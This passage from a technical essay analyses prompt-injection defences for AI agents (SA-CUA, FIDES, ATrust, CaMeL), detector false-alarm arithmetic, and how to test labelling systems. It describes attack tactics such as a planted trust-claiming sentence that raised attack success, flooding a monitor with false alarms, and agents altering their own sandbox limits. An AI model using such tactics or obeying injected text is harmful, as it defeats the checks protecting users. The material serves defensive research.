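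A check can safely endorse a value only if the value can't influence how the check works. The value should affect the result, but it must not affect what the program tests, which reference it consults or what counts as a pass. Costa and colleagues mention the equivalent principle for secrets, that a system should release them only when nothing untrusted has influenced the decision.

SA-CUA, which checks untrusted values against trusted sources before the agent may act on them, provides a good example: the name of a software package that the agent finds in a forum post. Suppose the user wants to install a tool for editing photographs, and a post gives the name of the package to download. An attacker could have written the post and put a malicious package there under a similar name. The agent could check the name in several ways:

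- **Ask a model whether the post looks genuine.** The model reads the attacker's arguments, so she influences the check.
- **Follow the post's link to the "official" documentation.** The attacker chose the link, so she also chose the reference.
- **Search for the name in a public package registry.** The attacker doesn't control the registry, but in many registries anybody can add a package. A match shows that the package exists, and the malicious one exists too.
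- **Compare the name, character by character, with the one on the developer's own site, which the agent reached without using the post.** The attacker controls neither the reference nor the comparison, so only the genuine name passes.

Only the last check justifies raising the label. It also makes the forum post almost unnecessary, because the agent could have taken the name directly from the developer's site. In a sound endorsement, the agent often takes the value from the trusted source and uses the untrusted one only to decide where to look. When no trusted source has the value, as with the supermarket's account number in SA-CUA's tests, the agent has to stop or ask the user.

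Even a sound check leaves the attacker some choice if it accepts more than one value. For example, an address that matches the user's contact list belongs to one of her contacts. But if the list has 200 names, an attacker who supplies the address can still pick any of them, including a colleague who shouldn't see the sales report. The check should accept only the address of the colleague the user named.

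### Answers too small to hold an instruction

FIDES also has a form of endorsement that restricts answers, as UCM does, instead of verifying a value. Costa and colleagues add each answer's type to its label and rank the types by how much information they can hold. A policy can then let the agent act on an untrusted yes or no but not on untrusted free text.

Suppose the user asks her agent to read three e-mails and add a meeting to her calendar if one of them requests it. FIDES keeps the e-mails in a variable and has a quarantined model answer yes or no to whether they contain a meeting request. The planner receives only that answer. If it is yes, the quarantined model puts the date, time and participants into a second variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading it. The sender of an e-mail can make the agent add a false meeting, but can't make it do anything else.

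This is safe only when neither answer can do serious damage. A single yes-or-no answer can do such damage if the question is "Has the customer approved the payment?" Small answers also add up. Ten yes-or-no answers allow 1,024 outcomes and twenty allow more than a million, but the join of two yes-or-no labels is still a yes-or-no label. A policy that checks only the type therefore treats an agent that has relied on twenty such answers the same as an agent that has relied on one. A designer could deal with this by counting the answers, or by fixing all the questions in advance, as Choudhary and colleagues require.

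The AgentDojo tests don't show how well this works. Costa and colleagues left typed answers out of the version they evaluated, because most of the benchmark's tasks didn't need them.

### Letting a model decide what to trust

Fixed checks work badly when the user can't say in advance what the agent will need. A website may ask for a code that it has just sent by e-mail, for instance, and the agent can't finish the task without following that instruction. Zhang and Lu (2026), in *ATrust*, argue that defences which trust only the user's request throw away too much of this material. Their alternative is a trusted set that grows during the task:

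1. The set begins with only the user's request.
2. When a tool returns something, a small language model splits it into segments and marks each one as related or unrelated to the task, judging by what is already in the set.
3. The system discards the unrelated segments, condenses the related ones and adds them to the set.
4. The planner uses the enlarged set to choose its next action, and the small model uses it to judge the next result.

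The small model has 4 billion parameters, and Zhang and Lu trained it for this job on 1,030 examples. They tested ATrust on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with 60 longer tasks and 560 attack cases, in which outside content often contains instructions that the agent really does need. The results on AgentDyn include the following:

| Agent model and defence | Attacks succeeding | Completed under attack | Completed, no attack |
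|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, none | 50.19% | 37.02% | 45.00% |
| GPT-4o-mini, ATrust | 3.61% | 46.20% | 43.33% |
| GPT-4o, none | 37.80% | 55.52% | 53.33% |
| GPT-4o, CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, ATrust | 4.37% | 61.13% | 63.33% |

CaMeL stopped every attack on these tasks but completed none of the tasks. ATrust stopped most of the attacks, and the GPT-4o agent completed more tasks with it than without it. Discarding irrelevant text seems to help an agent stay on task as well as protect it. These results make ATrust an attractive defence for long, open-ended tasks.

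As endorsement, however, ATrust fails the requirement that the value must not influence the check, because the model that decides what to admit reads the text it is judging. In Zhang and Lu's experiments, replacing that model with GPT-4o-mini raised attack success from 3.61% to 23.74%. With Qwen3-Coder, a model more than a hundred times larger, it reached 35.06%. Special training clearly helped, and greater size did not make up for its absence.

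Zhang and Lu also tried two adaptive attacks, using GPT-4o-mini as the agent. PAIR, an automated method that rewrites an attack repeatedly, raised the success rate from 3.61% to 8.26%. Putting the sentence "The following information sources are all trusted and useful" in front of the original injection raised it to 12.11%, more than three times the original rate. Both figures are far below the 50.19% for an unprotected agent, but they concede that ATrust is not fully robust to such manipulation. Since one generic sentence raised the rate this much, an attacker who studied the admission model could probably raise it further.

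In the ordinary tests, letting the trusted set grow made attacks less successful. When Zhang and Lu stopped it from growing, so that the model judged everything against the user's request alone, attack success rose to 14.04%. The extra context evidently helped the model recognise injections unrelated to the task. But a growing set could also let mistakes build on one another, since each admitted segment becomes part of the evidence for judging the next. An attacker who got one false statement admitted early might exploit this. Neither of the adaptive tests was designed to measure that risk.

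Relevant content also isn't always trustworthy. ATrust works because a typical injection is unrelated to the user's request. In one of Zhang and Lu's examples, a user wants to keep enough money in her account for her electricity bill and send Alice the rest. ATrust removes an injected instruction to enter the user's bank details on a fake site, and keeps the bill amount of $156.90. If the attacker could change that amount, the false figure would be just as relevant as the true one, so a learned filter couldn't catch it by checking what the task needs, and the agent would send Alice the wrong sum.

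A more cautious design would use ATrust's model only to remove text that looks irrelevant, and would leave the "untrusted" label on everything else. A mistake by the model could then expose the planner to an injection but could not authorise a payment. This would give up some of ATrust's advantage, because a fixed policy would again block consequential actions that depend on outside content. In the electricity example, the agent would have to show the user the amount and its source, and wait for her to approve the transfer.

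## How few errors a security boundary can allow

Asking a customer to approve a transfer protects her only if she reads the request. She is less likely to read it if nearly all the earlier requests were false alarms. When attacks are rare, even an accurate rater produces mostly false alarms.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a rater checks a million items, 100 of them hostile. It catches 99% of the hostile items and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. None of the ready-made detectors that Fomin tested on indirect attacks came close to these rates.

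| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

The rater misses one attack and raises 10,098 alarms, of which 99 (just under 1%) are real. For half of the alarms to be real, the rater could wrongly flag only about one harmless item in 10,000, a hundredth as many as it does now.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this arithmetic to programs that search computer logs for signs of a break-in. Its hypothetical example is a small office network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two attacks a day, each leaving traces in ten records. If the program caught every attack and wrongly flagged only one harmless record in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it caught only 70% of attacks at the same false alarm rate, 58% would be real. But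 if it caught every attack and wrongly flagged one harmless record in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. The share of alarms that are real therefore depends much more on the false alarm rate than on how many attacks the program catches.

Nobody knows what proportion of the content agents meet is hostile. Seip and colleagues cite a 2026 crawl by Khodayari and others that found 15,300 injections at 1.2 billion web addresses, or about one per 78,000. At that rate, only about one in 800 of the rater's alarms would be real. Agents may meet injections more often than this, because the crawl could have missed well-hidden ones and attackers have good reason to post where agents shop rather than on an average page.

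Only one of the 989,902 items that the rater doesn't flag is hostile. But even a system that trusted every item would be right 99.99% of the time, because only 100 of the million items are hostile. Neither figure measures how hard it would be for an attacker to write an item that the rater misses.

### What false alarms do to the people who check them

Suppose the customer's agent reads 200 items a day and asks her about each one the rater flags. In a year she would see about 730 false alarms and seven real attacks. Clicking "approve" every time would be right 99% of the time, so she would learn to do that. If she refused only half of the real attacks the rater flagged, the two together would stop 49.5% of attacks, even though the rater still caught 99%.

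When Axelsson wrote, nobody had run experiments in computer security on how people respond to false alarms. He relied on studies of people who supervise power stations, paper mills and large ships, and concluded that most operators would have lost all faith in a system by the time half its alarms were false. The comparison with a customer buying a tie is indirect, but she has less training than a plant operator and is probably in more of a hurry, so it gives no reason to expect her to tolerate more false alarms.

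An attacker can also cause more false alarms on purpose. Axelsson repeats the old advice that burglars should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms. In the bow tie shop, the attacker could spend a few weeks posting harmless reviews that set off the detector, then post the real injection.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is expensive because most are false, while ignoring them makes the detector useless. The paper studies policies that include a waiting time. An agent could similarly hold a flagged payment for an hour while the shop looks at the review. This would help when the agent is buying a bow tie, but not when it is buying a ticket for a train that leaves in ten minutes.

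A system can avoid much of this by hiding flagged content without asking anybody. Hiding 1% of honest reviews would hardly affect the customer's choice of tie. If the system hid "Add to cart", she would notice, but she would have one broken purchase instead of two questions a day.

Microsoft argues that requiring human approval scales poorly and makes people less vigilant, and it wants agents to ask only when something important is at stake, such as sending information to someone who did not already have access to it. The request can then name the recipient and the source of the untrusted data, so the user has something specific to check.

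Before the agent starts, SA-CUA uses a model to check whether the user has described the task precisely enough for the system to verify the values it will need. For example, a request for a package that can print coloured text in the terminal passes, but a request to do whatever the screen says goes back to the user because it would let an attacker define the task. This is a good time to ask the user, since no attacker's text could have influenced the question yet. However, Seip and colleagues automatically replaced rejected tasks with more precise versions in their tests, so the results don't show whether real users would tolerate rewriting theirs.

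### What repeated attempts do

A 1% miss rate means that one attempt has a 1% chance of success. If the attacker can make *n* independent attempts, and each gets past the rater with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 100, that is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. She reaches an even chance after 69 attempts.

| Miss rate | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
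|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

To limit an attacker to a 1% chance of getting through at least once in 10,000 attempts, the miss rate would have to be about one in a million. A program can make 10,000 attempts by e-mail in an afternoon.

Real attempts are not independent. Many raters give the same text the same label every time, so reposting a blocked review doesn't help the attacker. But once a review gets through, her chance of success when reposting it rises from 1% to close to 100% until somebody fixes the error. She also learns from her failures, as in Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks, so her fiftieth draft is usually better than her first. But a hundred versions of the same bad idea may all fail, in which case the formula overstates her chances.

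An error in a rule also spreads to every page that shares the rule, as happens in SA-CUA and UCM. Suppose a labeller writes rules for 10,000 kinds of page and makes a serious mistake in ten of the rules. An agent that opens a random kind of page has a one in 1,000 chance of opening one with a faulty rule. An attacker who can run the labeller may find one of the ten and post only on pages of that kind, and every agent that opens those pages will see her text.

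A rule that marks the wrong container as trusted reveals everything inside it, so one mistake can expose many pieces of text. In Seip and colleagues' test of mismatched rules, 707 pieces of untrusted free text became visible. Sharing rules across pages also helps the defender, because correcting one rule protects every page that uses it.

Monitoring makes repeated attempts harder for the attacker. David C expects attackers to have to refine their injections, and advises developers to log what the model reads, writes and does. Failed tool calls may reveal an attack early. If the shop closed an account after five failed attempts, an attacker would have about a 5% chance of success per account at a 1% miss rate. With twenty accounts, the attacker would again have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

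### What a test with no errors proves

SA-CUA exposed none of the 6,467 untrusted rows that could hold free text. That doesn't show that its true error rate is zero, but statistics can put an upper limit on the rate. If the true rate is *p* and the samples are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* samples is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

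(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If the true error rate were higher than this, fewer than one test in twenty would show no errors. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996.

For 6,467 rows, the limit is 0.05%. But the rows are not independent, because a single rule may decide the label of every comment on a page. If only the captures are independent, the same result supports only a much weaker claim.

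| What counts as one sample | Number | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted rows with free content | 6,467 | 0.05% of rows |
| Screen captures | 160 | 1.9% of captures |
| Captures, leaving out repeats with a cookie banner | 137 | 2.2% of captures |
| Web domains | 18 | 15% of domains |

(With so few domains, 3/*n* is a little too high, so the last row solves the equation exactly.)

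Even 18 is a generous count of the domains tested. The English and Simple English editions of Wikipedia count as two domains although they run on the same software, and Python's documentation contained no untrusted rows for a labeller to expose. The number of domains matters most to a designer who wants to know whether SA-CUA will work on a shop it has never seen, and a failure on one new domain in seven would be consistent with the test. That is an upper limit, so the true rate could be far lower, and SA-CUA's design gives some reason to expect that.

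The calculation also assumes that the samples are a random selection of the content the system will process. Seip and colleagues studied a few well-known sites in depth, which is sensible for developing a labeller but provides weaker evidence about the rest of the web.

A test in which no attack succeeds also gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. SA-CUA stopped all the attacks in 185 tasks, so its failure rate on similar tasks could be as high as about 1.6% if the tasks are independent. Many of them are variations on a few themes, so the real limit is higher. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten attacks in its test, which is consistent with falling for up to 26% of similar attacks.

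To show with 95% confidence that a labeller fails on fewer than one site in 1,000, a tester would need about 3,000 unrelated sites with no failures. A single failure among *n* sites would raise the upper limit on the failure rate from about 3/*n* to 4.7/*n*. The expert who labelled pages for Prismata took about an hour per page, so labelling one page from each of 3,000 sites would take more than a year and a half of full-time work.

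These limits describe how often errors occur among samples like those in the test. They don't cover inputs that an attacker selects, because an attacker looks for the ones that cause errors. Few places on the web lack the cues that Prismata needs, but an attacker can choose to post in one of them.

### The dispute over probabilistic measures

Microsoft says that security "can't depend solely on probabilistic mitigations". It assumes, as a rule of thumb, that a prompt injection or a mistake by the model can make an agent do anything that a user's request could. Microsoft therefore wants ordinary code to decide whether to allow each action, using labels that an attacker can't manipulate and ignoring the model's assessment.

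David C takes much the same view of design. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component with privileges that outsiders can trick it into misusing. He thinks developers should put more effort into limiting what the system can do than into keeping malicious text away from the model. He approves of a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from somebody, its privileges drop to that person's. This is Biba's low-water mark policy in everyday language. David C thinks an application that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

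The hard part is getting the labels. Microsoft suggests that software can safely infer some of them from what a tool's developer declares about the tool. For example, results from a tool that reaches the open internet are untrusted, and results from a tool that requires a login are private. This method uses no language model, but it gives everything a tool returns the same label, so the whole bow tie page would get one label. It also relies on the developer to describe the tool honestly.

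*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) shows how to report a guarantee and a probability separately. The design ranks each input by how it arrived, with the operator's instructions first, then the user's request, retrieved documents and web content. Ordinary code chooses the task and approves any outside action using only the trusted inputs. A language model then rewrites lower-ranked text as plain statements of fact, to remove any commands before the text can affect the answer.

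If the ranks are right and nobody has tampered with the code, the rule about actions provably holds, so web content cannot authorise a payment however many times an attacker tries. The rewriting has no such proof, only a measured success rate. Together with tags that tell the model each input's rank, it raised the share of attacks that failed to influence the answer from 27% to 94%, and it lowered the quality of ordinary answers by about 4%. When attackers adapted, 87% of attacks failed. At that rate, if attempts were independent, five of them would give an attacker an even chance of influencing the answer.

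That is an honest way to describe a defence, although the evidence comes from one researcher working with one model. The defence also wouldn't help much in the bow tie shop, because the shop's buttons and the malicious review both arrive as web content and get the same rank.

Seip and colleagues defend inferred labels because treating the whole screen as untrusted would be secure, but the agent couldn't do anything with it. They are as sceptical of detectors as Microsoft is, and say that neither training a model to resist attacks nor filtering its inputs can provide a guarantee. Yet their own guarantee depends on a language model writing the right labelling rules.

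The best argument for SA-CUA is that the model proposes its rules without reading the page's text, so an attacker may find a mistake but can hardly cause one. SA-CUA comes close to meeting Microsoft's requirement that attackers can't manipulate the labels, but a label can be wrong even if nobody manipulated it.

The second part of the argument is that the system limits the harm from the mistakes that remain. SA-CUA hides whatever no rule covers, blocks clicks on hidden regions and checks untrusted values before the agent acts on them. If it can't construct a mask after three tries, it stops instead of showing the agent an unprotected screen. Villa and Tan make a similar case for Prismata, where the agent can use a button only if two separate permissions both allow it.

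Containment has gaps too. Seip and colleagues acknowledge that SA-CUA doesn't protect secrets, so the agent could still reveal them in a public post. They also let the system use GitHub to verify the names of software projects, even though anyone can upload material there, because many tasks would otherwise be impossible. UCM has no such checks on values, and its developers found that one wrong label left it about as weak as a defensive prompt. Inferred labels are therefore much easier to justify in a system that limits the damage of an error than in one that relies on the labels alone.

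Supporters of detectors make a more modest claim. Nasr and colleagues consider them a useful layer of defense, and David C accepts techniques that make injection harder, as long as nobody mistakes them for a cure. He is wary of filters that look for known phrases, since an attacker can reword an injection in endless ways.

Ariel Fogel, who contributes to the security project OWASP and works for the security vendor Pillar Security, wants several layers of defense that also act after an attack has begun. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), he recommends live monitoring, automatic ways to stop an agent, and login credentials that soon expire. Fixed rules can fail even when code enforces them reliably, because the rules themselves may be flawed. Fogel reports that in some attacks, the list of permitted commands already included everything the attacker needed, and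 in others, the agent's own output changed the limits of the sandbox that was supposed to contain it.

Fogel is similarly cautious about two popular rules of thumb. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with outsiders. Meta's "rule of two" allows an agent at most two of these in a session without human approval. Fogel thinks both rules help limit damage, but says researchers have shown attacks that need only two of the three properties.

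Official guidance mostly treats prompt injection as a risk to manage. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) warns that agents inherit the weaknesses of language models, including prompt injection. Six agencies from five countries jointly issued this guidance, including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, according to the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026). Writing for the UK centre, David C says that no product can fully remove the risk, and that the people responsible for a system have to manage the remaining risk through the system's design and operation.

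All of these positions allow probabilistic measures somewhere in the system. They disagree about whether a label that a model inferred may give an agent permission to do something it otherwise couldn't. Inferred labels are a reasonable basis for permission to press "Add to cart" with a $50 spending limit, where a mistake costs little, but not for permission to send a card number, however well the labeller did in tests.

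### A test protocol

A useful test begins with a written description of the attacker. It should state where she can post, how many attempts she gets, and whether she can see the user's request, the agent's responses or the labelling rules. Seip and colleagues let their attacker post in only one place and hid the user's request from her. Those limits fit a stranger on a forum but not a colleague who knows what the user is working on. If the labeller is public, the test should give the attacker a copy.

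The tester then counts false trust by element, page and session. A page fails if it exposes any untrusted free text. If 1% of pages fail independently and a session covers 20 pages, about 18% of sessions will include a failure. If the failures come from a shared rule, fewer sessions will be affected, but those sessions may be exposed on every page. The tester needs both the page and session counts to distinguish these cases. The tester should also report false distrust, because a system that hides everything has no false trust.

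The test should use sites that are new to the system. The tester freezes the labeller and its instructions, draws sites at random, and counts sites that share software as one site. The tester should also try rules on pages they were not written for, since that is how they will be used. When Seip and colleagues did this with pages of the same kind, the share of trusted rows that SA-CUA hid on web pages rose from 56.3% to 63.8%, so a test on the original pages alone would have overstated the system's usefulness.

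Next, attackers get time and a budget to adapt. Their first goal should be to get text into a region that the system labels as trusted, whether or not the agent then obeys it. If the test counts only text that the agent obeys, it can miss labelling errors when the agent is cautious. The tester records how many attempts the first success takes, how often the same text works again, and how many other pages it works on.

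Details of the attacks can distort test results. Seip and colleagues noticed that some models recognised an injection by its opening words, "ATTENTION ATTENTION", and that others worked out from the web addresses that the site was a mock-up, so they removed both clues. Some of the original attacks in WASP also required so many steps that an agent might appear to resist only because it didn't finish them. The researchers therefore included goals that the agent could reach on the same page, after one click or after several.

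Finally, the tester deliberately gives one untrusted region a trusted label and measures what an attacker can do with it. UCM's developers ran a test of this kind, but a tester should try the most damaging region, not just a typical one. The tester should report the most money the agent could spend, the data it could reveal, and how long the error would last before somebody corrected it.

The tester should also multiply the loss by the number of agents that share the rule. If 10,000 customers' agents use the same faulty rule for the bow tie shop and each can spend $50, one error puts up to $500,000 at risk. If each can spend $2,000, it puts up to $20 million at risk. Lowering the limit from $2,000 to $50 takes one line of code, while showing that the labeller makes 40 times fewer errors would take a test about 40 times as large.
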